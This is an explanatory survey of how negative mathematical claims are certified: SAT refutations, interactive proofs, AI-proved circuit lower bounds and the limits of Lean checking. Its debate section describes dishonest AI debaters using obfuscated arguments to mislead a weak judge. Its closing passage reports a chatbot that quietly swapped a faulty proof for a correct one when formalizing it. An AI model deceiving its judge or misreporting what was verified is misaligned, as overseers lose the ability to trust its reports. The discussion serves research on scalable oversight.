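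The checker could also contain errors. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes one that has been formally proved correct. Testing it on the Pythagorean problem took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as solving the problem again had taken. The result holds if the clauses express the problem correctly, which neither the solver nor the checker can establish. Heule and colleagues kept the risk of a mistake in the clauses small by generating them with a 19-line program that a person can read.

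The third row concerns the value of Schur number five. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) showed that it is 160 and used a formally verified checker to confirm the two-petabyte proof that it is no larger.

For the empty hexagon, the link between the clauses and the problem is much less obvious. *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. There are infinitely many ways to arrange the points, so the encoding ignores coordinates and records only whether the path through each three points turns clockwise or anticlockwise. Thirty points have 4,060 triples, and their turns determine whether there is an empty hexagon.

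The original paper only sketched the argument that the clauses match the geometry. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) completes it in Lean, proving that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause. The proof also justifies the shortcuts in the clauses, such as the assumption that the points run from left to right in a convenient position. It shows how to move any arrangement into such a position without affecting its empty hexagons.

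The proof shows only that any real arrangement of points of the kind sought would give a setting that obeys the clauses. This is enough for a negative claim, because if no setting obeys the clauses, no such arrangement exists. But some settings that obey the clauses may match no real arrangement, so if the solver had found one, the team would still have had to check whether real points could produce it.

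Subercaseaux and colleagues then generated the clauses from Lean and ran the search again, which took 25,876.5 core-hours. A separate verified checker, cake_lpr, rather than Lean, checked the resulting refutations while the solver was running, so nobody had to store them. Trusting the theorem therefore requires trusting Lean for the geometry and cake_lpr for the search.

### How long a refutation can get

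A witness is usually short, but a refutation is not guaranteed to be. One value per variable is enough to show that a list of clauses has a solution, and Heule and colleagues note that a computer can check their split of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second.

Resolution is a method of refutation with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x, or B". Armin Haken's *The intractability of resolution* (1985) applies it to clauses stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 561 clauses and 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Anyone can refute the claim by counting pigeons and holes, but Haken proved that a refutation by resolution needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

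The obstacle is the resolution rule, though. In 1976 Stephen Cook had found short refutations of the pigeonhole clauses by also allowing new variables that abbreviate combinations of old ones. Heule and colleagues explain that the format they used for the Pythagorean triples is as powerful as resolution with such abbreviations, up to a polynomial factor in length. The format therefore allows a short refutation of the pigeonhole clauses, but a solver still has to find it.

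Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that there is a format in which every impossible list of clauses has a short refutation if and only if NP equals coNP. Problems in NP have short, quickly checkable witnesses for "yes" answers, and problems in coNP have them for "no" answers. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that in any format some impossible lists have only very long refutations. Nobody has proved that they differ, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because NP and coNP would be equal if P equalled NP.

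Even if the classes differ, a particular long refutation may have a short alternative that nobody has found. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a human-readable proof or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best possible. They can imagine that the theorem also holds for every larger number of groups, with proofs that grow so fast that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the general statement.

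### Colouring the plane

The plane has infinitely many points, so no solver can check all its colourings. But Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős published a theorem in 1951 which implies that if k colours aren't enough for the plane, they aren't enough for some finite set of its points. A finite search can therefore prove that k colours aren't enough for the plane, if someone finds the right points.

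De Grey (2018), in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5*, found such a set for four colours by combining smaller pieces. One piece contains 52 copies of a hexagon with its centre. In every four-colouring of this piece, at least one copy has three points of the same colour. De Grey then attached further points to each copy that prevent any three of its points from sharing a colour.

The 509-point network that Jaan Parts derived from this work is no longer the smallest. Heule and Przybocki (2026), in *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph*, started from 14 points and repeatedly added the points that were at distance one, in a fixed set of directions, from the most existing points, until they had 1,233. They then removed points that the solver's refutations rarely used. Removing any point from the resulting 449-point network makes a four-colouring possible.

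The basic encoding has a variable for each combination of point and colour. One clause per point requires the point to have a colour, and four clauses for each of the 2,198 pairs at distance one prevent the two points from sharing a colour, for a total of 9,241 clauses. The network looks the same after a seventh of a turn, and swapping colours keeps a valid colouring valid, so Heule and Przybocki could reduce the 2,187 ways to colour the neighbours of the centre to six cases. One combined refutation proves that the six cases suffice and that each is impossible. They also confirmed every distance with exact integer arithmetic, because rounding could make two points look exactly one unit apart when they aren't.

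A solver took about three seconds and some 70,000 contradictions to rule out four colours for Parts's 509-point network, but 8,266 seconds and 73 million contradictions for the smaller, 449-point network. So a smaller object doesn't necessarily have a shorter certificate. *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (Parts, 2020) proves that four colours are not enough with an argument that a person can check by hand, without a solver.

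Search failed for five colours, and OpenAI's proof instead converts any five-colouring into a "weak measurable" one. In such a colouring, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, and pairs of points of the same colour at distance one are negligibly rare. Areas help because they allow averaging, and Kenneth Falconer used them to rule out measurable four-colourings in 1981, more than 35 years before de Grey ruled out the rest.

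The colours in an arbitrary colouring may be scattered too wildly to have areas. Koshelev, Kupavskii and Voronov (2026), in *Ordinary and measurable colorings of Euclidean three-space*, explain how the proof avoids this problem. It first keeps only points whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients). These points can be listed one after another. It then averages over many shifted and rotated copies of the colouring to get a random colouring, in which two points at distance one still never have the same colour. Next, it discards the part of this random colouring that changes abruptly under tiny shifts. The hardest step, called a rigidity theorem in the paper, shows that discarding this part never gives two points at distance one the same colour. What remains is smooth enough to have areas.

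The second half of the proof rules out weak measurable five-colourings. According to the outline in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it examines the colours on circles around a point and shows that almost every direction can have at most two. OpenAI formalized the proof in Lean, but the proof contains no finite set of points that needs six colours. By de Bruijn and Erdős's theorem, such a set must exist, so there must also be a certificate that a SAT checker could confirm. Heule and Przybocki know of no such set, and the theorem does not indicate how large one would be.

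The answer for the plane is now 6 or 7. In *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable colourings*, Davies (2026) conjectures that it is 6, which a single six-colouring would prove. Koshelev and colleagues adapted the new method to space and showed that at least seven colours are necessary, improving the previous bound of six. A finite search can't prove lower bounds on algorithms, because those bounds have to hold for infinitely many input sizes.

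### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

If a certificate is too long to read, a checker can instead question whoever makes the claim. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time but can flip coins. The verifier tolerates a small, known chance of being fooled.

In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave an example in which a prover claims that two networks are not isomorphic, meaning that no renaming of the points of one turns it into the other. With 20 points, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 renamings to rule out, and no short certificate for such claims in general was known at the time.

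Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two networks.
2. The verifier renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which network it came from.

Suppose one network is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. The prover can always answer correctly, because renaming the points doesn't turn a hexagon into two triangles. The same holds for any two non-isomorphic networks, since the prover has time to try every renaming. If the networks are isomorphic, a randomly renamed copy of one looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of the other, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess, and is right half the time. A false claim that the networks differ therefore has a 1 in 2^20 (1 in 1,048,576) chance of passing 20 rounds.

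Unlike a certificate, the record of this exchange can't convince anyone but the verifier. The prover and verifier could have agreed on the coin flips in advance, so only the verifier knows that the test was fair.

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the claim that a list of clauses has no solution. It turns each clause into an algebraic expression that is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y or z" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z). For the six points, let P be the product of all 40 such expressions. P is 1 for a colouring without a one-colour triangle and 0 for any other, so the sum of P over all 32,768 colourings is the number without such a triangle. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

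The verifier avoids computing this long sum. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by a fixed prime q, say one just over a billion. The prover sends a polynomial g(X), which should be the sum of P over all colourings of the other 14 edges, with the first variable left as X. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number r below q, and asks the prover to justify g(r), which is a claim about a sum with one fewer variable. After 15 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier can calculate P directly from the 40 clauses.

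If a good colouring existed, the prover would have to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Each edge is in four triangles and so in eight clauses, which means these polynomials have degree at most 8. Two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than eight values of X. Because the verifier picks r at random, it fails to detect a false polynomial with probability at most 8/q. Over all 15 rounds, the probability is at most 120/q, about one in eight million.

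Adi Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. The result, IP = PSPACE, also means that interactive proofs can't go beyond this class. PSPACE includes claims with many alternating layers of "for some" and "for every", such as "White has no winning strategy", since a winning strategy must give White a good move after every reply by Black.

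The verifier has little work to do, but the prover can have an enormous amount. For the Pythagorean triples, a prover who followed these steps literally would have to add up about 2^3,744 terms in the first round, which no computer could do. Real solvers succeed because they skip almost all of the combinations. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) narrows this gap for one family of solvers with a prover that takes only a constant factor longer than the ordinary algorithm. In the paper's tests, the chance of accepting a false answer was at most one in ten billion.

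### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) borrows from this theory the idea that a weak judge can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which made the better case. The challenges come from the opponent instead of coin flips. If both sides play perfectly, debate with a polynomial-time judge can also settle every question in PSPACE.

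Debate is attractive for negative claims because if one system asserts that no object of some kind exists, its opponent can win by producing one. If the argument is a long division into cases, the opponent only has to name one that fails. Cases in the Pythagorean refutation took about a minute each to check on average, so a judge could settle a dispute over one case in about a minute instead of spending 16,000 hours checking all of them.

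But an opponent who names no failing case may have been unable to find it, and the theorem avoids this problem only by assuming perfect play. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the flaw is, even if the honest debater is sure there is one. Dishonest debaters win if the judge accepts such arguments because nobody has located an error, but honest debaters lose too if the judge rejects them on suspicion.

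For example, suppose a debater falsely claims that the Pythagorean problem has no valid split for the numbers up to 7,824, and divides the claim into the million cases used by Heule and colleagues, who found that exactly one of them has a solution. An opponent who knows a valid split can point to that case, but one who doesn't can only pick at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

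In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the opponent's task. The prover still breaks the claim into smaller claims, but the opponent, now an estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

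In the example, the estimator can give each case a 99.9999% probability of having no solution. If it treats the cases as independent, the probability that none of the million has a solution is only about 37%. To defend the claim, the prover has to show that some estimate is wrong, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't do that any better than the estimator can. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent.

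One of these assumptions is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. This is a serious restriction for negative claims. When 7,825 replaces 7,824, the claim becomes true, but the estimator can still give the same answers. Each estimate is then too low by one part in a million, which is too little for the honest prover to demonstrate, but together these errors reduce the estimated probability of a true claim to 37%. A refutation that needs every one of its million cases is therefore very unstable. An honest prover would need a different argument that depends less heavily on each step, and nobody has one for the Pythagorean triples.

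## Lower bounds and impossibility theorems proved by AI

A claim that no fast algorithm exists covers infinitely many algorithms, so no finite search can prove it. A proof first defines a computational model, which specifies what operations an algorithm may use and how to count them. It then identifies a quantity that must stay small whenever the operation count is low. If every algorithm that does the task makes this quantity large, then no algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, can do the task with a low operation count.

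### Sorting and trisection

Sorting by comparison is the standard example of a lower bound. In this model, a method gets information about the items only by checking whether one is smaller than another, and it is measured by the number of comparisons it makes. Five different items can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. A method that makes at most six comparisons can produce at most 2^6 = 64 sequences of yes/no results, so at least two orders must produce the same sequence. The method then rearranges both in the same way and gets at least one of them wrong. Any correct method, however it chooses its comparisons, therefore needs at least seven in the worst case.

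Seven comparisons are also enough to sort five items. The first two compare two separate pairs, and the third compares the larger items of those pairs. This gives a chain of three items in known order, plus a fourth item that is smaller than the largest item in the chain. Two more comparisons place the fifth item in the chain, and another two place the fourth.

For n items, the same argument shows that at least log₂(n!) questions, rounded up, are necessary. Sometimes more are needed. For 12 items the bound is 29, but in 1965 Mark Wells showed by computer search that 30 are necessary.

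The model covers only methods that sort by comparing items. Sorting a million exam papers this way takes at least 18.5 million comparisons. But if the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, one can sort the papers into 101 piles, one for each mark, in about a million steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't involve comparing papers with each other.

Finding a good definition of the model can take a long time, as it did for trisecting angles with ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel published the impossibility proof in 1837, after algebra had made "construction" precise. A construction starts from two points one unit apart. Each step draws a line through two known points, or a circle around one known point through another, and adds the points where lines and circles cross to the known points. Finding the coordinates of a crossing means solving an equation of degree one or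 two, which takes only arithmetic and square roots.

The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that it satisfies. Square roots can only produce numbers of degree 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would produce the number x = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. No fraction solves this equation, so it doesn't factor into simpler ones. Therefore x has degree 3, and no ruler-and-compass construction can produce it.

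The theorem rules out only a general method for trisecting angles with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. A 90-degree angle is easy to trisect with those tools, and Archimedes could trisect any angle by using a ruler with two marks on it.

### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant differs from the permanent only in its minus signs, but these make it far easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn most of the table into zeros before multiplying. The same step changes the permanent. For a 30-by-30 table, a circuit can compute the determinant in about 810,000 operations, while the permanent takes about 970 billion with a well-known formula, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026).

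In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. The class VP contains the polynomials that do have such circuits. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many terms, if a small circuit can compute each term. Valiant showed that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of a polynomial-size matrix of variables and constants. So if the permanent had small circuits, VP and VNP would be equal.

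A weaker result illustrates how such bounds work. A formula is a circuit that can't reuse intermediate results. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves that any formula for the n-by-n permanent must have size at least about n⁴/log n. The proof treats the permanent as a polynomial in a block of about log n entries, no two in the same row or column. The coefficients are then polynomials in all the other entries.

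Suppose the formula uses the block's entries L times. The parts of the formula between those uses reduce to roughly L numbers. The coefficients depend only on these numbers, so at most about L coefficients can vary independently. But about n² of the permanent's coefficients vary independently, so the formula must use the block's entries at least about n² times. The table splits into about n²/log n such blocks, which gives about n⁴/log n uses in total.

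Circuits can reuse results, which defeats this argument. In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that circuits for the permanent need about n² log log n operations, barely more than the number of entries in the matrix. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that this result excited him most of the ten OpenAI had just released. Two commenters on the post were unimpressed because the proof applied a technique from the 1980s. One added that it couldn't separate the permanent from polynomials that are easy to compute, which made it hard to see how it could lead to VP ≠ VNP.

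Three months later, two proofs raised the lower bound above every polynomial. Anthropic's proof, released on November 23, shows that at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations are needed. OpenAI's followed less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound as slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. The best known circuits need about 2^n operations, so a huge gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

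Both bounds are about very large n. If c were 1, Anthropic's formula would require only about 2.9 million operations for a table with 1,000 rows, or under three per entry. It would exceed n^10 only when n has more than 300 digits.

Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs compress something in a highly non-trivial way and finish with a diagonal argument. A diagonal argument defines an object that differs from every item on a list, from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on. Here the list would consist of small circuits. To argue this way, one assumes that the permanent has small circuits and uses them to compress other computations. With enough compression, a small circuit would compute a polynomial defined to differ from everything small circuits compute, which is a contradiction. 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some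 ideas and differ at several key steps.

The formal proofs differ a lot in length. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean code about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean code has about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

Anthropic's paper "VP ≠ VNP over every field" proves that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits over any field except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The title is still accurate because other polynomials in VNP separate VP from VNP there.

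The proofs also settle an older question about writing a permanent as a determinant. This is easy for a 2-by-2 table, because the permanent ad + bc is also the determinant of the table with rows a, −b and c, d. For a larger n-by-n table, one may use a bigger determinant, each of whose entries is a sum of constant multiples of the original entries plus a constant. Aaronson points out that the proofs imply the size of this determinant must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

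None of this settles whether P equals NP. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial whatever numbers go in, and unlike an ordinary program, it can't look at their digits. For example, a program that only has to say whether the permanent of a table of whole numbers is odd can compute the determinant instead, because the two differ only in the signs of their terms, which don't affect whether the total is odd. According to Naru News, a proof of P ≠ NP in its circuit form would imply VP ≠ VNP, though in some number systems this also requires another conjecture, and nobody knows of an implication in the other direction. 张 cites Varun Kanade of Oxford, who thinks P versus NP will need new methods.

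VP ≠ VNP is still some evidence for P ≠ NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs.

### Matrix multiplication

OpenAI's October algorithm lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25, and many researchers had expected the exponent to reach 2 eventually. It can't go below 2, because the product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries. The known lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², so nobody could rule out an exponent of exactly 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected a proof that the exponent is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

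OpenAI's 111-page paper of November 24 proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. It also gives a lower bound for every n from 2 upwards. An arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, not counting additions (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For n = 10,000, this bound is 500 million, twice Bläser's, while the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications. Below about n = 625, Bläser's bound is stronger. For 2-by-2 matrices, the new bound is only 3 multiplications, although the true minimum is 7.

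The proof depends on a different task, checking whether all the words in a list are different. OpenAI's model represented these checks as tensor networks built from small nodes, each involving at most three bits. One part of the proof shows that the computational resources these networks need, per bit of input, must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the word length.

If a multiplication algorithm had an exponent below 2.25, one could use it repeatedly to rebuild each network so that it required less computation each time. Eventually the network would require less than the proven minimum, so no such algorithm exists. The value 2.25 comes from the geometry of the rebuilding step. The paper gives each network a "price" that behaves like a distance. The critical case for matrix multiplication is a tripod with three equal arms, which yields a ratio of 9/4.

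The statement that Lean checked is a little narrower than the paper's main theorem. It is that programs that add, subtract and multiply but don't divide have a best exponent of 9/4 in every number system. It doesn't include the exact minimum of n^2.25/2. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that one can remove divisions without changing it in infinite number systems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof, in which two separate checkers accepted all of the roughly 258,000 lines.

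The theorem doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of numbers. Digits allow tricks that arithmetic circuits can't perform. For example, one can compute 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 by multiplying 2003 by 5004 to get 10,023,012, whose middle digits, 023, are the answer. This takes one multiplication instead of two, but the numbers are longer, so the trick doesn't save work by itself. The theorem doesn't rule out, however, that some method that reads digits could beat n^2.25. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity that "the good money" is on the same bound holding for Boolean circuits but on nobody proving it for a long time, though his own comment on this is to wait 35 days.

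The paper contains a lower bound for Boolean circuits that check whether all words in a list are different. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it when they read the proof. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI had not drawn attention to it. For a list with n bits in total, the circuit needs at least about n·(log n)^η gates, for some η above zero whose value the proof doesn't determine. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were constant multiples of n.

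OpenAI's Lean code covered the tensor networks but not the circuits. Go Check Yourself filled this gap by proving in Lean that any Boolean circuit with s gates converts into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so if the network has to be large, the circuit does too. The bound is far from proving P ≠ NP because it concerns an easy task. Sorting a list and comparing neighbours quickly finds any repeated word. A circuit proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that some problem in NP needs more gates than any polynomial.

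### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into N numbers that describe its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, computes them in about N log N steps. Researchers have long wondered whether the log N factor is necessary.

The usual model for this question is the linear circuit, in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. A circuit's size is its number of gates. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about N log N gates are necessary if no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value.

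Every value in the circuit is a weighted sum of the N samples, so the weights of any N values form an N-by-N table, which has a determinant. Let D be the largest determinant, ignoring signs, for any N of the values computed so far. Before the first gate, D is 1. Each gate at most doubles D, because a determinant that includes the new gate's weights is at most the sum of two earlier ones. The Fourier transform's table has determinant N^(N/2), so the circuit needs at least (N/2)·log₂N gates. For eight samples, the determinant is 4,096, or 2^12, so the circuit needs at least 12 gates.

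This argument fails if a gate can multiply by a million, because D can then grow a millionfold in one step. Without the limit on constants, nobody could prove that the Fourier transform, or any other explicitly given linear task, needs more than a constant multiple of N gates.

OpenAI's 41-page paper, also released on November 24, gives bounds for circuits with arbitrary constants. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that at least a constant times N·√(log N) gates are necessary, and that N·(log N)^(1/2+ε) are enough for any positive ε. For large N, the new circuits use fewer gates than the minimum in Morgenstern's theorem, which is possible only because some of their constants are larger than the theorem's limit of 1.

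The new lower bound uses a different quantity, which combines the rank of a table with its number of nonzero entries. A table has low rank if all its rows are combinations of a few of them. The proof turns any linear circuit with too few gates into the sum of a low-rank table and a table with few nonzero entries, and the Fourier transform can't be written as such a sum. The bound still holds if the circuit's output differs from the Fourier transform by an error of the same form.

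Lean checked the upper and lower bounds, including the case where one circuit processes many signals at once. The paper also derives a result about multiplying polynomials, which the formal proof doesn't cover.

The theorem rules out linear circuits with fewer gates, but it doesn't limit the running time of real software. The model leaves out memory use and data movement, and it allows constants too large or delicate for practical use. The new upper bound won't speed up audio software. For a million samples, log₂N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation would be only four or five times faster, before counting the constant factors that the formula omits.

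### The Unique Games theorem

A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Each rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. With the values 0 to 4, for example, a rule could be "y is x plus 2, going back to 0 after 4". If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for a single unknown and using the rules to work out the others. But if even the best solution breaks 1% of the rules, this method can spread errors through the whole puzzle.

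In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that puzzles called unique games are very hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI included a proof of this conjecture in its October release, which *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced along with a public repository of papers and Lean code. According to the abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives a fast procedure that converts any 3-SAT problem into a unique game. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, some answer to the game satisfies at least 99% of its rules. If it has none, no answer satisfies more than 1%. The proof also works for any other fixed percentages, as long as the first is below 100% and the second is above zero.

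An algorithm that could quickly tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. So the theorem rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the theorem is still true, but the algorithm exists. The bounds for the permanent, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform hold whether or not P = NP, but they apply only to restricted kinds of circuit, whereas the Unique Games theorem applies to all algorithms.

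The same group of papers proves limits for more familiar problems. One of these problems is to find the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every connection. A simple method repeatedly picks a connection with neither end in the set and adds both ends. The picked connections share no ends, and any valid set must contain at least one end of each, so the method's set is at most twice the minimum size. The new result is that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, this method has essentially the best guarantee any fast algorithm can offer.

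Another of these papers concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many connections between them as possible. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. Doing better by any fixed amount is also NP-hard.

Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem may have an algorithm that is fast on typical inputs, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest ones. It also rules out only polynomial running times. To conclude that a problem takes exponential time, researchers combine suitable reductions with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven.

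### A smaller result from a team of agents

AI lower bounds have come from released models as well as unreleased ones at large laboratories. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) used publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI to answer a question about two ways of describing a long string of letters.

A zipline program builds a string by interleaving shorter ones. Interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c, and a program can reuse the result as a piece of a longer string. An arithmetic repetition system instead copies letters between evenly spaced positions, with instructions like "fill positions 10, 13 and 16 with the letters at positions 2, 4 and 6". The size of a description is roughly the number of pieces or instructions in it.

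Kosoy, who introduced both kinds of description, had proved that for a string of length n, the smallest copying description is at most about n^(1/3) times as large as the smallest interleaving one. She asked whether this factor could be improved. Mayer's paper proves that the right exponent is 1/4. The factor is never more than 2n^(1/4), and for some strings it is almost that large.

For the lower bound, the agents constructed strings with a short interleaving program whose pieces contain random bits. They placed these bits at random offsets so that one copying instruction can't line up with many of them at once. For a fixed share of the program's pieces, one instruction supplies at most about (log n)² new random bits. Each string contains so many random bits that any copying description needs almost n^(1/4) instructions for each piece of the program.

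The question came from work on predicting the next letter of a sequence. Kosoy has a fast predictor that makes few mistakes on strings with a short copying description. If every string with a short interleaving program also had a copying description that was nearly as short, the predictor would make few mistakes on those strings too. Mayer's theorem rules out this argument, but not a different argument or a different predictor. Whether any fast predictor has such a guarantee for interleaving programs is still open.

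Mayer reports that the agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work, including work by the other company's models. He says he chose the questions, selected the results, read and edited the whole main text, and reviewed the proofs in the appendix. He also checked the main definitions and statements in the Lean code.

Lean checked every numbered definition, statement and proof step that is new in the paper, except for some comparisons with older measures of repetitiveness, which rest on other people's theorems. The agents formalized only a few of the cited results. They assumed any other cited comparison that a formal argument needed, so Lean has confirmed only that the conclusion follows if the comparison is true. The formal statements differ slightly from the printed ones, for example by giving explicit constants where the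 paper omits them. A file in the repository lists these differences.

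## What a proof checker does and does not guarantee

Most of the AI-written lower bounds come with the assurance that Lean has checked them. Kevin Buzzard, on Xena, gives four questions to ask before this assurance counts as support for a claim, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, with no hidden assumptions?
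4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the work of checking whether a proof compiles, what it assumes and whether it relies on a kernel bug. Checking that the formal statements match the paper's takes someone who understands the mathematics. When Buzzard wrote this in November 2026, many of the papers in OpenAI's October release had not yet undergone all of these checks, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

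### Whether Lean proved the right statement

Of the 290 theorems in the October release that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, but the proof of the conjecture itself still needs human referees. They have reason to be careful, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

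A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it is true and easy to prove than when it is false. Buzzard's careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to catch because zero is a counterexample, so Lean will reject every attempted proof and the author will look for the reason. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a true misstatement of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version requires the sum of the primes minus the target to be zero. But in Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this version for every even target from 6 upwards. For 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, although the pair had the right sum in only one of 999,998 test cases, when the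 target was 6.

A statement can also be hard to judge because of the definitions it depends on. Each term in a formal statement needs a definition in Lean, and so does each term in that definition, down to the basics. Experts have already checked the definitions in mathlib, but the author has to supply any that are missing. When Buzzard wrote his post, just stating the Hodge conjecture, an open Millennium Prize problem, took more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

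Buzzard gives an even larger example, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups announced by the company Axiom. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is a negative claim, that none are missing from a certain list. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked these lines. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

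That evidence rules out only one kind of mistake. If a mistake had turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a mistake that let too many groups onto the list would have made the theorem easier to prove.

Even when the statements match, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted that proof without ever checking the faulty one.

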